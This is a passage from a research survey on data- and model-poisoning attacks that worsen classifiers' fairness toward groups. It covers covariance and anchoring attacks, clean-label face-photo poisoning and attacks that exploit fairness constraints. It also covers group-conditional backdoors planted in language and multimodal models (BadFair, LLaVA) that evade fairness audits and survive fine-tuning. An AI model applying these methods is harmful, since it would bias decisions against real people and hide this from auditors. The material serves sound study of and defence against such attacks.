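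Mehrabi and colleagues built their first attack by reversing a method for training fair classifiers. That method limits the covariance between a person's group $z$ and their signed distance $d$ from the decision boundary, which is positive on the approval side and negative on the refusal side. The attack maximises this covariance. If $z$ is 1 for the advantaged group and 0 for the disadvantaged one, and $\pi$ is the advantaged group's share of the data, then

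$$\mathrm{Cov}(z, d) = \pi(1-\pi)\,\big(\bar{d}_A - \bar{d}_B\big).$$

The attacker therefore widens the gap between the two groups' average distances from the decision boundary. These distances change smoothly as the boundary moves, so the attacker can use the gradient. However, the covariance also rises when the model becomes more confident about people it would have approved anyway, even though this changes no decisions.

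In the full objective, the attacker maximises the model's ordinary error plus the covariance multiplied by a weight $\lambda$. This is essentially an attack on accuracy when $\lambda$ is small and mostly an attack on fairness when it is large. Mehrabi and colleagues used $\lambda = 1$ in their main tests, so the attack was designed to do both kinds of damage, and the objective did not reward hiding it.

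The algorithm moves only two records, one from the advantaged group with a favourable label and one from the disadvantaged group with an unfavourable label. All the poisoned data consists of copies of these two. On German Credit, which has 800 training records, a poisoning rate of 10% means 80 poisoned records. After each step, the algorithm moves the two records back to where an outlier filter would not remove them. *[Re] Exacerbating Algorithmic Bias through Fairness Attacks*, a 2022 reproduction by Nalmpantis, Panagiotopoulos and colleagues, describes two such filters. One removes points that lie too far from the centre of their class, and the other measures that distance only along the line between the two class centres. Forty identical records near the centre of their class would pass both filters.

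The anchoring attack needs no gradient. The attacker picks someone from the disadvantaged group with a favourable label and places poisoned records close to them, from the same group but with the unfavourable label. The attacker also picks someone from the advantaged group with an unfavourable label and surrounds them with records from that group carrying the favourable label. The poisoned records outnumber the original labels in both places, so the model's decision boundary shifts to fit them. The attacker may choose these targets at random, or choose the person with the most similar neighbours of the same group and label, so that the poison affects as many people as possible. In the experiments the permitted distance from the target was zero, so the poison began as exact copies of real people's records with the labels reversed. Anchoring therefore closely resembles the subpopulation attack,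 but it targets both groups at once.

Mehrabi and colleagues tested the attacks on German Credit, COMPAS and a survey from which the model predicted whether someone had ever used cocaine, with men and women as the groups. The covariance attack widened the statistical parity and equal-opportunity gaps the most. Anchoring usually widened them more than the loss function of Solans and colleagues did. An attack on accuracy alone greatly reduced accuracy but did little damage to fairness. Changing $\lambda$ made a clear difference at a poisoning rate of 100% and a subtle one at 10%.

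These comparisons favour the covariance attack in two ways. The algorithm computes the attacker's objective on the test set, which a real attacker would rarely have. The researchers also measure the damage on that set. Second, they ran the rival loss function inside their own optimiser instead of using the original attack.

Three teams tried to reproduce the study in 2022. Nalmpantis and colleagues confirmed most of its claims and published corrections to the rest. They also reversed the sign of the covariance term to make a biased dataset fairer. Tafuro, Lombardo and colleagues, in a report with the same title, could not reproduce the results from the paper alone and found it difficult even with the code. After rewriting parts of the code and making many assumptions, they obtained similar findings for three of the five main claims. The third report, Kirca, Hamerslag and colleagues (2022),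 in *[¬Re] Reproducibility Study of 'Exacerbating Algorithmic Bias through Fairness Attacks'*, is marked in its title as a failed replication. It seems safe to conclude that such poison can bias a small model, but the exact sizes and ranking of the effects are less reliable.

### Forcing a classifier to decide by group alone

Chan and Tong (2025) proved in *Adversarial Bias* that an attacker with unlimited poison can always turn naive Bayes, a simple model, into the most unfair classifier possible. That classifier approves everyone in the advantaged group and nobody in the other, so its statistical parity and equalized-odds gaps are both 1.

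Naive Bayes treats each feature as a separate piece of evidence. For an applicant with group $s$ and other features $x_1, \dots, x_K$, it gives each answer $y$ the score

$$P(y)\; P(s \mid y) \prod_{i=1}^{K} P(x_i \mid y)$$

and picks the answer with the higher score. It estimates these probabilities by counting training records. In all the poisoned records the label matches the group: favourable for the advantaged group, unfavourable for the other. The attacker adds enough of each kind to make the two labels equally common, so $P(y)$ no longer matters. The remaining features of each poisoned record take random values, which tell the model nothing about the label, so as the dose grows the product on the right also becomes the same for both answers. Only the evidence from group membership is left, and it grows without limit.

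The loan example from the first section shows how fast this happens. There are 900 applicants from A and 100 from B, and half of each group are good, so group membership is initially no evidence of whether an applicant is good. The attacker adds $k$ good applicants from A and $k$ bad ones from B. Coming from B now counts against an applicant by a factor of $(50+k)/50$, and coming from A counts in an applicant's favour by a factor of $(450+k)/450$.

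| Poisoning rate | Records added per group | Factor against B | Factor in favour of A |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 10 | 1.2 | 1.02 |
| 10% | 50 | 2 | 1.11 |
| 100% | 500 | 11 | 2.11 |

At a poisoning rate of 10%, the model refuses an applicant from group B unless the rest of the application favours approval by more than two to one. Changing the model's decisions about the smaller group takes less poison, because that group has fewer honest records to outweigh.

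The proof depends on the model using group membership as an input. If the victim leaves it out, this factor disappears from the score, and the poison can act only through features that differ between the groups. The proof also does not show how much poison is enough for a given dataset.

Poisoning with random feature values takes many records, and those records look odd, so the practical version copies real ones. The attacker trains a substitute model on the data poisoned so far and looks for people whose predictions do not yet match their group, such as members of the disadvantaged group whom the model approves. The attacker copies some of their records, sets the labels to match the group, adds the copies to the data and trains the model again. The method needs no gradients, so it can be used on decision trees. The attacker generates 100 candidate sets this way and keeps the one with the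 best combined score for unfairness and accuracy.

In each round, the algorithm also chooses which group to poison next by comparing a "continuous disparity margin" after adding $n$ records to one group or the other. If the probabilities are plain counts, adding $n$ favourable records to the advantaged group changes this margin by the same amount as adding $n$ unfavourable records to the disadvantaged group, so the published rule always ends in a tie. Chan and Tong did not test this step separately, so its contribution to their results is unclear.

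### What the damage costs in accuracy

Chan and Tong call their attack stealthy, meaning that a victim who doesn't monitor fairness may miss it. They write that it maintains overall performance, but their results show a large loss of accuracy. They added as many poisoned records as there were clean ones. They compared the attack with random anchoring, for which they kept the most unfair of 100 candidate sets.

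| Data | Victim's model | Chan and Tong: gap | Chan and Tong: accuracy | Anchoring: gap | Anchoring: accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| German Credit | Logistic regression | +0.828 | −0.235 | +0.370 | −0.065 |
| German Credit | Decision tree | +0.765 | −0.215 | +0.214 | −0.100 |
| Drug use | Logistic regression | +0.834 | −0.244 | +0.439 | −0.145 |
| Drug use | Decision tree | +0.729 | −0.205 | +0.113 | −0.132 |
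| COMPAS | Logistic regression | +0.770 | −0.281 | +0.665 | −0.134 |
| COMPAS | Decision tree | +0.775 | −0.306 | −0.036 | −0.017 |
| COMPAS | Nearest neighbours | +0.159 | −0.044 | +0.053 | −0.055 |

*Changes in equalized-odds gap and accuracy at a poisoning rate of 100%, from Chan and Tong.*

A developer whose recidivism model had lost 0.28 in accuracy would look for the cause even without a fairness audit. The attack is clearly stronger than anchoring, especially on decision trees, but with logistic regression on COMPAS it added about 0.1 more to the gap than anchoring did and doubled the loss of accuracy. The only case that might go unnoticed is the nearest-neighbour model on COMPAS, which classifies people by the most similar training records, but its gap grew by only 0.16.

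Much of this loss in accuracy is unavoidable. As an attack approaches maximal unfairness, the model's accuracy must approach that of a model that decides by sex alone. Based on the group sizes and label shares that Chan and Tong give, that accuracy would be about 51% in COMPAS, 59% in the drug survey and 61% in German Credit.

A smaller gap can be much cheaper. Suppose the clean model approves someone who has a probability $p$ of being deserving. Approval is right with probability $p$ and refusal with probability $1-p$, so poison that turns the approval into a refusal costs, on average,

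$$p - (1-p) = 2p - 1$$

correct decisions. For a borderline case, with $p$ near one half, the cost is close to zero. For someone with $p = 0.9$ it is 0.8. An attacker can thus open a modest gap almost for free by shifting the borderline cases in one group, and pays more for each person after that.

As in the loan example, a group's share of the data also limits how much an attack on that group alone can lower overall accuracy. In *Poisoned Acoustics* (2026), a study of models that tell vehicles apart by sound, trucks were about 3% of the examples. Relabelling 48 trucks as cars, which changed 0.5% of the training labels, made the model mistake about 96% of trucks for cars, while its overall accuracy stayed at 87.6%. An attack would be harder to hide in the datasets Chan and Tong used, because the disadvantaged group made up half of the drug survey, 68% of German Credit and 81% of COMPAS.

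Stealth is most plausible at low poisoning rates, where the evidence is thin. Chan and Tong plotted results for smaller doses and report that their attack usually widened the gap more than anchoring did, although anchoring was competitive against logistic regression and naive Bayes. But they give exact numbers only for a rate of 100%, which is far from the "small fraction" of data that their abstract mentions. Their attacker also had the victim's entire training set, and they leave to future work the case where the attacker's substitute model differs from the victim's. *Fairis* (2026), a study of fairness attacks on jointly trained models, points out that accuracy above chance is not by itself evidence of stealth, and this applies to all of these experiments. A claim of stealth needs to state how much accuracy the victim would tolerate losing.

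### Face photographs with correct labels

All of these attacks put wrong or contrived labels into the data, and a careful reviewer could catch some of them. *On Adversarial Robustness of Demographic Fairness in Face Attribute Recognition* (Zeng, Yue and colleagues, 2023) describes an attack that leaves every label correct. The victim's model predicts from a photograph whether the person is smiling, attractive or young, and the attacker wants it to perform worse for one sex.

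Suppose an attacker alters photographs of smiling men, changing the pixels by amounts too small for people to notice, so that the network's internal representation of each picture moves towards its representation of women. A second term in the objective keeps the network's prediction at "smiling", since the picture might otherwise drift towards an unsmiling woman and be useless for the attack. A human checker still sees a correctly labelled photograph of a smiling man. A model trained on many such pictures can learn to associate smiling with features typical of women, and fail to detect it in unaltered photographs of men.

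Zeng and colleagues computed the changes in two ways. In the domain-level version, they moved the whole group's distribution of representations towards the other group's. In the instance-level version, they trained an extra classifier to recognise sex and altered each photograph until the classifier's output resembled its output for a photograph from the other group. They balanced the training data between the sexes, poisoned 5% of it, and added an equal number of clean pictures from other groups so that the set still looked balanced.

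| Task and photographs | Gap before | Gap after | Largest gap from four other attacks | Accuracy before | Accuracy after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attractiveness, CelebA | 0.009 | 0.508 | 0.063 | 77.3% | 68.0% |
| Smiling, CelebA | 0.018 | 0.155 | 0.025 | 92.0% | 89.4% |
| Age, CelebA | 0.029 | 0.357 | 0.056 | 80.3% | 74.4% |
| Age, FairFace | 0.065 | 0.332 | 0.099 | 74.2% | 72.3% |

*Statistical parity gap and balanced accuracy of a small network, LightCNN-9, under the domain-level attack, from Zeng and colleagues.*

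The FairFace result is better evidence that the attack can be stealthy than anything in Chan and Tong's table. The gap grew by 0.27 while accuracy fell by only about two points, although anyone who compared the sexes would see the difference. Smiling was the hardest task to corrupt. This fits the idea that tasks with more borderline cases are easier to corrupt, since people mostly agree on who is smiling, whereas attractiveness is a matter of opinion and many faces lie near the boundary. A larger network, VGG-19, was roughly half as vulnerable on most tasks.

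The size of the effect is uncertain. When Zeng and colleagues doubled the amount of poison in a later experiment, the domain-level gap for attractiveness was lower, at 0.451. Unlike the covariance attack, this attack does not use the test data, but it assumes the attacker knows the network's design and parameters. In the experiments, the attacker computed the disguise using the part of the network that turns pictures into internal representations. The victim kept that part unchanged and retrained only the part that makes the final decision. If the victim retrained the whole network, the representations would change, and those of the altered photographs of men might no longer resemble those of women.

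## Why models trained to be fair can be easier to poison

A developer who finds a gap between groups can add a fairness constraint to training, which keeps the gap below a set limit. This usually works on clean data, but it can backfire on poisoned data because the constraint gives each record from a small group more influence over the model, and an attacker can supply such records.

### How a constraint magnifies a small group's records

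In ordinary training every record counts equally, so a group with 7% of the records has roughly 7% of the influence. Equalized odds, a fairness constraint, instead requires the true positive rate and the false positive rate to match across groups, and each group's rates count equally, however small the group. With two groups and two labels, the training data fall into four cells, and a single record changes a rate most in the smallest cell.

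Chang, Nguyen and colleagues (2020), in *On Adversarial Bias and the Robustness of Fair Machine Learning*, attacked fairness-constrained models trained on COMPAS. Their clean training set held about 2,111 records. Only about 152 were positive records from the smaller racial group, where positive was the rarer label. One such record shifts that group's true positive rate by 0.66 percentage points, while one of the larger group's roughly 671 positive records shifts its rate by 0.15 points. At a poisoning rate of 10%, the attacker adds 211 records, enough to outnumber the clean records in the smallest combination of group and label.

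Suppose an ordinary model classifies the 152 clean records correctly and the 211 poisoned ones wrongly. Its true positive rate for the smaller group, measured on the training data, is then 152 out of 363, or 42%, while the larger group's may be close to 100%. An unconstrained learner can leave this gap in place. A learner that must satisfy equalized odds exactly has to close it, and one way is to lower the larger group's rate to 42% as well. On clean test data, the smaller group's rate is still close to 100%, so the larger group's rate is about 58 percentage points lower.

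### The attack on COMPAS

In the most restricted version of the attack, the attacker could only add real people's records from a separate pool, with their labels unchanged. The algorithm scores each candidate by adding the current model's penalty on it to a multiple of the gap that would arise if all the poison were copies of that candidate. It then adds the highest-scoring candidate, slightly updates a stand-in model and repeats. The most effective version used an unconstrained model as the stand-in, and most of the records it picked fell in the smallest cell. The attack was designed to lower accuracy, so the wider gap was a side effect.

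| Victim's model | Gap, clean | Gap, poisoned | Accuracy, clean | Accuracy, poisoned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unconstrained | 0.21 | 0.26 | 93.7% | 87.6% |
| Gap limited to 0.1 | 0.11 | 0.29 | 94.0% | 80.6% |
| Gap limited to 0.01 | 0.06 | 0.37 | 93.5% | 73.1% |
| Exact equalized odds | 0.07 | 0.53 | 87.4% | 71.6% |

*Equalized-odds gap and accuracy on COMPAS test data at a poisoning rate of 10%, averaged over 100 runs, from Chang and colleagues. The attacker only chose which genuine records to add.*

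The tighter the constraint, the more damage the attack did. The exactly constrained model had a gap of 0.53, close to the rough calculation above. The larger group suffered most of the accuracy loss in the constrained models, whereas the smaller group lost more in the unconstrained model. Letting the attacker also change labels added little damage, with gaps of 0.39 and 0.55 for the two strictest models. Records drawn at random from the same pool produced gaps of only 0.11 and 0.13, so most of the damage came from the careful selection of records.

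The comparison with the unconstrained model is imperfect because Chang and colleagues attacked that model with poison computed only to lower its accuracy. An attacker trying to widen the gap could have pushed it above 0.26.

The researchers had also removed the hard examples from the clean data. Logistic regression reaches only about 67% accuracy on the full COMPAS data, so they kept the 60% of records that were easiest for a preliminary model to classify. They put the other 40% in the attacker's pool, where these hard records made up four fifths of the total. The attacker was therefore adding real people's records, but mostly ones like those the researchers had filtered out of the training and test sets. The same additions would probably have changed less if the training set had contained its natural share of hard cases.

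On Adult, where the researchers removed only the hardest 10%, the effect was much weaker. The gap rose from 0.03 to 0.19 under exact equalized odds and from 0.04 to 0.07 under the limit of 0.01. Adding randomly chosen records with reversed labels raised the gap further, to 0.24 in both models. The smallest subgroup, women with high incomes, made up only 2.6% of the training data, and the attacker's pool ran out of their records before the attack reached its quota.

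In *Poisoning Attacks on Fair Machine Learning*, Van, Du and colleagues (2021) let the attacker choose how much weight to put on damaging accuracy and how much on damaging fairness. Their algorithm judges each candidate record by what it adds to the poison already chosen, rather than by the effect of adding copies of it. On COMPAS, with all the weight on fairness and only genuine records to choose from, the attack raised the equalized-odds gap of an exactly constrained model from 0.095 to 0.190. An attacker who could alter the records' features did better against a model with a fairness limit of 0.05, raising the gap from 0.082 to 0.207 and reducing accuracy from 94.8% to 89.7%. With all the weight on accuracy, choosing genuine records cut that model's accuracy to 79.6% but also narrowed its gap to 0.061.

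These increases are far smaller than the jump to 0.53. The choice of algorithm seems to explain part of the difference, since Chang and colleagues' second algorithm, which kept a fairness penalty in its stand-in model, reached only 0.25 against exact equalized odds. Both teams found that constrained models can become less fair under attack, but the size of the effect is uncertain.

### Cancelling the constraint by editing group membership

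An attacker may want only to disable the developer's fairness measures. In *Breaking Fair Binary Classification with Optimal Flipping Attacks*, Jo, Sohn and Lee (2022) calculated the smallest number of data changes that makes a learner with an equal-opportunity constraint return the model it would have chosen without the constraint. The model does not use group membership as an input. The attack that needs the fewest changes alters some people's recorded group but no features or labels.

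In the loan example from the first section, the clean model approves 405 of A's 450 good applicants and 40 of B's 50, a gap of 0.10. Suppose an insider takes five of the ten good applicants from B whom the model refuses and records them as members of A. In the altered data, the model appears fair because it approves 40 of 45 good applicants in B (88.9%) and 405 of 455 in A (89.0%). It is still the most accurate model, because changing someone's recorded group does not change whether the model was right about them. A learner with an equal-opportunity constraint can therefore keep this model, and the real gap of 0.10 remains.

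If $N_A$ and $N_B$ are the numbers of good applicants, $G$ is the equal-opportunity gap and $t$ is the true positive rate for both groups together, the minimum number of changes is

$$\frac{G}{\max(t,\,1-t)} \cdot \frac{N_A N_B}{N_A + N_B}.$$

The second fraction is never larger than the smaller group's count, so an attacker needs few poisoned records to cancel a constraint that protects a small group. Here the formula gives 5.06, which the attack rounds down to five records in a thousand. The proof of optimality assumes a deterministic learner with unlimited data and computing power.

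Jo and colleagues tested the attack on 6,000 artificial records with three fair-learning methods, two of them designed to withstand corrupted data. They measured the gap between a group's true positive rate and the overall rate. Changing the group entry in 3.2% of the records widened this gap for all three methods, from 0.05 to 0.14, from 0.06 to 0.19 and from 0.03 to 0.08. Accuracy also rose for all three, in one case from 81% to 88%, so a developer who monitored only accuracy would see an improvement. It rose because satisfying the fairness constraint reduced accuracy less than it had before the attack.

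Fair representation learning takes a different route to fairness. A neural network condenses each person's record into a list of numbers that carries as little information as possible about their group, so that any classifier built on those numbers should treat the groups alike. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Poisoning Fair Representations*, reversed this by altering the features of some training records without touching their labels. To measure how well the numbers reveal group membership, they used

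$$s = (\mu_A - \mu_B)^\top (S_A + S_B)^{-1} (\mu_A - \mu_B),$$

where $\mu$ is a group's average representation and $S$ is its spread. The score is high when the two groups form separate clusters. The attacker adjusts the poisoned records until the training step they cause points in the direction that raises $s$, so the victim's own training pulls the groups apart. Each altered feature must stay within the range of the clean data, and a penalty keeps the number of altered features small.

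The attack worked against four methods with as little as 5% of the training data poisoned, but the attacker had complete knowledge of the victim's model. Liu and colleagues also derived the minimum share of poisoned data the attack needs, which grows with the noise in the training steps and shrinks when the victim trains on larger batches. Ordinary representations often reveal group membership anyway, so this attack, like the one on group labels, mainly removes a protection that an unconstrained model never had.

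### What an attacker can force on any learner

A better learning algorithm might avoid some of this damage. Theorists study how much it could avoid using a model called malicious noise, in which the attacker controls each training record with probability $\alpha$, independently of the others. The attacker knows the learning algorithm, the true population and all the remaining data, and can replace the controlled records with anything, but cannot choose which records to control. The poisoning rate is about $\alpha/(1-\alpha)$.

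Konstantinov and Lampert (2021), in *Fairness-Aware PAC Learning from Corrupted Data*, studied learners that must pick from a fixed set of deterministic rules, which always give the same answer to the same input. They proved that for some sets of rules, whatever the learner does, there is a population and an attacker that defeat it at least half the time. The chosen rule then has a statistical parity gap that exceeds the gap of a better rule in the set by at least

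$$\min\left\{\frac{\alpha}{2P_0P_1(1-\alpha)},\; 1\right\},$$

where $P_0$ and $P_1$ are the two groups' shares of the population. With $\alpha$ at 1%, the excess is 0.02 if the groups are equal in size, 0.06 if the smaller group is a tenth of the population and 0.51 if it is a hundredth. More data does not help.

The proof uses two possible populations that differ only in two rare kinds of applicant. In the first population, applicants of one kind belong to the smaller group and deserve approval, while those of the other kind belong to the larger group and do not deserve it. In the second, this is reversed. The attacker replaces the records they control with rare cases from the other population until both populations produce the same training data. Each population has a different correct rule, and the learner cannot determine from the data which one to use.

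The same theorem gives a loss of accuracy of at most about $\alpha/(1-\alpha)$, so the large harm is to fairness. Another theorem covers a stealthy attack, in which the chosen rule is as accurate as any in the set but its gap is too wide by at least $\alpha/(2P_0)$ or 1, whichever is smaller. For a group that makes up a tenth of the population, corrupting 1% of the data can add 0.05 to the gap without reducing accuracy. Similar bounds hold for equal opportunity, with the smaller group's deserving members in place of the whole group. Konstantinov and Lampert also constructed learners whose losses stay within a constant factor of these limits.

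The results are about the worst case. For instance, if the rules the learner can choose from include one that refuses everyone, the learner can always be perfectly fair by choosing it, though that rule is useless.

### How random decisions limit the loss of accuracy

Blum, Okoroafor and colleagues (2023), in *On the Vulnerability of Fairness Constrained Learning to Malicious Noise*, gave the learner more freedom. Their learner can take any rule in the set and randomise it. With probability $1-p$ the answer follows the rule, and with probability $p$ the rule is ignored and the answer is an approval with probability $q$. The learner can choose $p$ and $q$ separately for each group. It must satisfy the constraint exactly on the corrupted data, and the researchers studied how much accuracy it loses on real people compared with the best fair rule.

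| Constraint | Loss of accuracy in the worst case |
|---|---|
| None | proportional to $\alpha$ |
| Demographic parity (a statistical parity gap of zero) | proportional to $\alpha$ |
| Equal opportunity | proportional to $\sqrt{\alpha}$ |
| Equalized odds | a constant, even for very small $\alpha$ |

*Bounds for randomised learners under malicious noise, from Blum and colleagues.*

The loan example shows where the differences come from. Suppose there are 900 applicants from A and 100 from B, half of each group is good, and a rule approves all the good applicants and none of the bad ones, which satisfies all three constraints. For simplicity, suppose also that B's bad applicants all have identical records, and that the attacker adds ten records to the data instead of replacing any. Each added record matches those of B's bad applicants, except that it is labeled "good".

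The rule now violates demographic parity because it approves 50 of the 110 people recorded in B, or 45%, against 50% in A. A learner with only a few deterministic rules might have to replace this rule with a much worse one. A randomised learner can keep it and approve each refused applicant from B with probability 1/12. On average, this approves five of the 60 people refused, which raises B's rate to 55 out of 110, or 50%. Among the real applicants, this means about four wrong approvals in a thousand decisions. If B were smaller, the same ten records would distort its approval rate more, but the correction would also apply to fewer people. The two effects roughly cancel, so the bound doesn't depend on group size.

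Equal opportunity is harder to repair. The rule approves 50 of the 60 people from B whom the data describe as good, and everyone from A whom the data describe as good. To equalise these rates, the learner can approve everyone in B who looks like a bad applicant, making 50 wrong approvals, or refuse a sixth of A's good applicants, making 75 wrong refusals. Any mix of the two produces at least 50 errors. Randomisation cannot separate the ten false records from the real bad applicants because they look the same.

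For equalized odds, suppose B has only ten members and A has 990. The attacker adds a twin for each member of B, with identical features and the opposite label. No rule can then tell good from bad within B, so B's true positive rate must equal its false positive rate. The constraint forces the same on A, so the learner has to approve good and bad applicants in A at the same rate and gets half of those decisions wrong, which means ten false records have caused 495 errors. An unconstrained learner that could treat the groups separately would make at most ten errors on real people, all of them in B. Relaxing the constraint to permit a gap of 0.1 helps only a little, because the error rate in A is still at least 40%.

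Blum and colleagues say that Konstantinov and Lampert proved a constant loss of accuracy for both demographic parity and equal opportunity, but Konstantinov and Lampert's theorems state something weaker. Blum and colleagues' own more hopeful bounds concern accuracy and do not cover how fair the model is to real people. In the demographic-parity example, the constraint holds on the corrupted data, but the model approves 54% of B's real applicants and 50% of A's. If B had ten members instead of 100, the same attack would cause fewer than two extra errors per thousand decisions, but the gap between the groups' real approval rates would be 17 percentage points. Randomisation keeps the model accurate, but an attacker may still succeed in favouring a small group.

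The COMPAS experiment fits this theory. Both methods that Chang and colleagues used to enforce fairness already produce randomised classifiers. The exact method, for example, takes an ordinary model and changes some of its answers at random, with probabilities that depend on the person's group and the model's original answer. The models were still vulnerable, but they had to satisfy equalized odds, and randomisation gives no general protection under that constraint.

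### Whether to drop the constraint

Developers with clean COMPAS data would have lost more than they gained by dropping the constraint. The limit of 0.01 cut the gap from 0.21 to 0.06 and lowered accuracy by 0.2 points. Without it, they would be accepting a known gap to avoid a larger one that appears only under attack. Unconstrained models can be poisoned too, and the attacks in the previous two sections mostly targeted them. Dropping the constraint for fear of the attack on group labels would also produce the model that attacker wanted.

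Whether a fairness constraint helps also depends on the source of the errors in the data. In 2019 Avrim Blum and Kevin Stangl proved that an equal-opportunity constraint can recover the best classifier from data in which one group is under-represented or mislabelled. Chang and colleagues point out that the proof assumes unlimited data, separate classifiers for each group and errors that fall evenly. A constraint can therefore correct some kinds of ordinary bias, but an attacker who knows about the constraint can place errors where it is most sensitive.

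In theory, the choice of constraint makes a large difference. Equalized odds is the most fragile of the three, and demographic parity loses the least accuracy under attack, although it ignores who deserves approval. The size of the smallest cell also matters. If that cell in COMPAS had held 1,000 records instead of 152, the same 211 additions would have made up 17% of it instead of 58%, and the constraint would have had far less distortion to correct.

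Most of the experimental evidence comes from 2020 to 2023 and from small models, often logistic regression. Ruiz Guinazu's 2026 retest also found that constrained models were easier to poison than ordinary ones, but it too used small models. How strongly the effect carries over to large neural networks remains uncertain.

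## Hidden triggers and tampering with the model itself

The attacks described so far leave a model that treats a group worse all the time, so an auditor with correct labels can find the harm by comparing the groups. A group-conditional backdoor is harder to find because the model treats the groups alike on ordinary inputs and fails one of them only when the input contains a trigger. Auditors who do not know the trigger will not have it in their test data, so the model passes the audit.

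An attacker can plant such a backdoor through data poisoning or model poisoning. Model poisoning can also bias a model without any trigger, as attackers in federated learning have mostly tried to do.

### A gap that appears only with the trigger

Suppose the loan model from the first section has a backdoor that is triggered when the requested amount ends in 37 cents. Two equally qualified applicants, one from group A and one from group B, can both get a loan of $5,000. If they each ask for $5,000.37, the model still approves the applicant from A but refuses the one from B.

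Luo and Shu (2026), in *Anchoring Bias*, state the attacker's aim as two conditions. Let $a_T$ and $a_O$ be the model's accuracy on the target group and on everyone else, and let $a_T^\tau$ and $a_O^\tau$ be its accuracy on the same inputs with the trigger $\tau$ added. The attacker wants

$$|a_O - a_T| \approx 0 \quad \text{and} \quad |a_O^\tau - a_T^\tau| \gg 0.$$

To get there, the attacker trains the model to minimise the sum of three average penalties:

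$$\mathbb{E}\,[\ell(x, y)] \;+\; \mathbb{E}_{O}\,[\ell(\tau(x), y)] \;+\; \mathbb{E}_{T}\,[\ell(\tau(x), y^*)].$$

The first keeps the model's answers to ordinary inputs correct. The second keeps its answers correct for everyone outside the target group even when the trigger is present. The third trains the model to give the attacker's chosen answer $y^*$ when the trigger appears in an input from the target group.

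An attacker who can choose which applications to mark could plant an ordinary backdoor and mark only B's applications, so they do not need the group condition. The condition matters when the trigger appears in everyone's applications, for instance when a price-comparison website adds 37 cents to every application it submits. The condition also makes the backdoor harder to detect, since detection programs usually search for a trigger that works on any input.

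### Backdoors in text classifiers

In *BadFair*, Xue, Lou and Zheng (2024) planted a group-conditional backdoor by altering only the training data. In their main test, the language model RoBERTa classified online comments as toxic or harmless. The target group was comments about Jewish people, and the trigger was a few inserted words that would make the model label toxic comments in that group as harmless. The group depends on what a comment is about, not who wrote it, so people who post abuse could add the trigger themselves.

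The obvious method, inserting the trigger into some comments about the target group and relabeling them as harmless, produced an ordinary backdoor that worked almost equally well on comments about other groups. The model could fit the training data by learning that the trigger means "harmless", whatever the group. Xue and colleagues then also added the trigger to comments about other groups but kept their correct labels, so the model had to use both the trigger and the group to fit the data. This weakened the trigger's effect on the target group, so they used a substitute model to search for more effective trigger words.

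| Poisoned examples | Trigger works: target group | Trigger works: other groups | Accuracy gap with trigger |
|---|---|---|---|
| All groups, relabelled | 98.1% | 97.9% | 0.4 |
| Target group only, relabelled | 97.6% | 97.4% | 1.5 |
| Plus other groups with correct labels | 79.5% | 24.4% | 25.6 |
| Plus optimised trigger words | 91.1% | 21.8% | 45.5 |

*Effect of each step on RoBERTa, with gaps in percentage points, from Xue and colleagues.*

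Without the trigger, the model's accuracy fell only from 89.3% to 88.4%, and the gap between the groups rose from 2.7 to 3.2 points. For comparison, Xue and colleagues ran Jagielski and colleagues' subpopulation attack on the same data. That attack cut accuracy to 71.2% and produced a gap of 75.8 points on ordinary comments, which any comparison of the groups would reveal.

The results were similar for two other language models, including the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3, and for two other kinds of text. Across all nine combinations of model and text type, the accuracy gap with the trigger was between 43 and 79 points, while the gap without it rose by less than one point. This is strong evidence that a backdoored classifier can pass a fairness audit on clean data. However, in the comparison with the subpopulation attack, Xue and colleagues used a poisoning rate of 15%, which is high for an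 outsider who can alter only part of a dataset.

*FABLE* (Liang, Cheng and colleagues, 2025) also uses triggers but does not hide its effects in this way. It aims to damage accuracy as well as fairness in detectors of abusive language. The attack inserts a trigger word into harmless texts associated with a minority group and relabels them as abusive. The targets were detectors of toxic comments, with Black and white people as the groups, and detectors of sexist tweets, with women and men as the groups.

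| Data | Detector | Gap before | Gap after | Accuracy before | Accuracy after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Toxic comments | Standard | 0.015 | 0.020 | 73.6% | 65.2% |
| Toxic comments | Trained to be fair | 0.011 | 0.103 | 72.7% | 64.9% |
| Sexist tweets | Standard | 0.066 | 0.083 | 89.0% | 83.8% |
| Sexist tweets | Trained to be fair | 0.108 | 0.192 | 87.3% | 75.2% |

*Statistical parity gap and accuracy of detectors based on the language model BERT, from Liang and colleagues.*

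The attack barely widened the gap in the standard detectors. It did more harm to the detectors trained to be fair, just as the attacks on fairness-constrained models in the previous section did. All four lost at least five points of accuracy, a drop their owners would probably notice.

Liang and colleagues do not report results separately for texts with and without the trigger, so it is unclear whether the bias stays hidden until someone uses the trigger. They suggest that the inserted words act as noise that skews predictions for the group. If so, FABLE is closer to label flipping than to a backdoor. The choice of labels to flip strongly affected the bias. On the toxic comments, relabelling the minority's harmless texts as abusive gave a gap of 0.112, and relabelling the majority's abusive texts as harmless gave 0.091. Flipping the labels in the opposite direction gave gaps of only 0.027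 and 0.036.

### Whether a backdoor survives further training

Many companies download a ready-made model and train it further on their own data. This tends to weaken a backdoor, because the new training overwrites part of what the model had learned. Luo and Shu designed a backdoor to survive this further training in multimodal models, which answer questions about images. They assume the attacker is a supplier who controls the training of the released model and knows roughly what customers will use it for, but has no access to their data.

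Luo and Shu added two techniques to the three penalties above. The first shapes how the model represents images internally. The trigger should barely change the representation of an image from outside the target group, but it should move the representation of an image from the target group away from its usual place and into a tight cluster with other triggered images from that group. They expect further training to shift such a cluster as a unit, whereas scattered points would drift apart and the backdoor would fade. In the second technique, rehearsal, the supplier repeatedly trains the model on tasks like those of future customers and adjusts the trigger to work on the changed model, so that the trigger comes to depend on features that further training leaves alone.

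In the main test, LLaVA, a 7-billion-parameter model, had to diagnose skin lesions from photographs. The trigger combined a pattern spread over the whole photograph with text added to the question, and was meant to make the model answer "melanoma" for women.

| | Women | Men | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| At release, no trigger | 83.9% | 75.6% | 8.4 |
| At release, with trigger | 11.3% | 60.5% | 49.2 |
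| After two updates, no trigger | 96.1% | 95.5% | 0.6 |
| After two updates, with trigger | 62.3% | 93.2% | 30.9 |

*Accuracy on skin images, with gaps in percentage points, for one of three update methods, from Luo and Shu.*

The final gap was 28 and 33 points with the other two update methods. Luo and Shu also adapted BadFair and TrojFair, a similar attack on image classifiers, to the same model. Their gaps were wider at release, at 56 and 64 points, but shrank to 6 and 9 points after the two updates shown in the table. Removing either of the new techniques narrowed the new attack's final gap, to 18 points without rehearsal and 24 without the shaping of representations.

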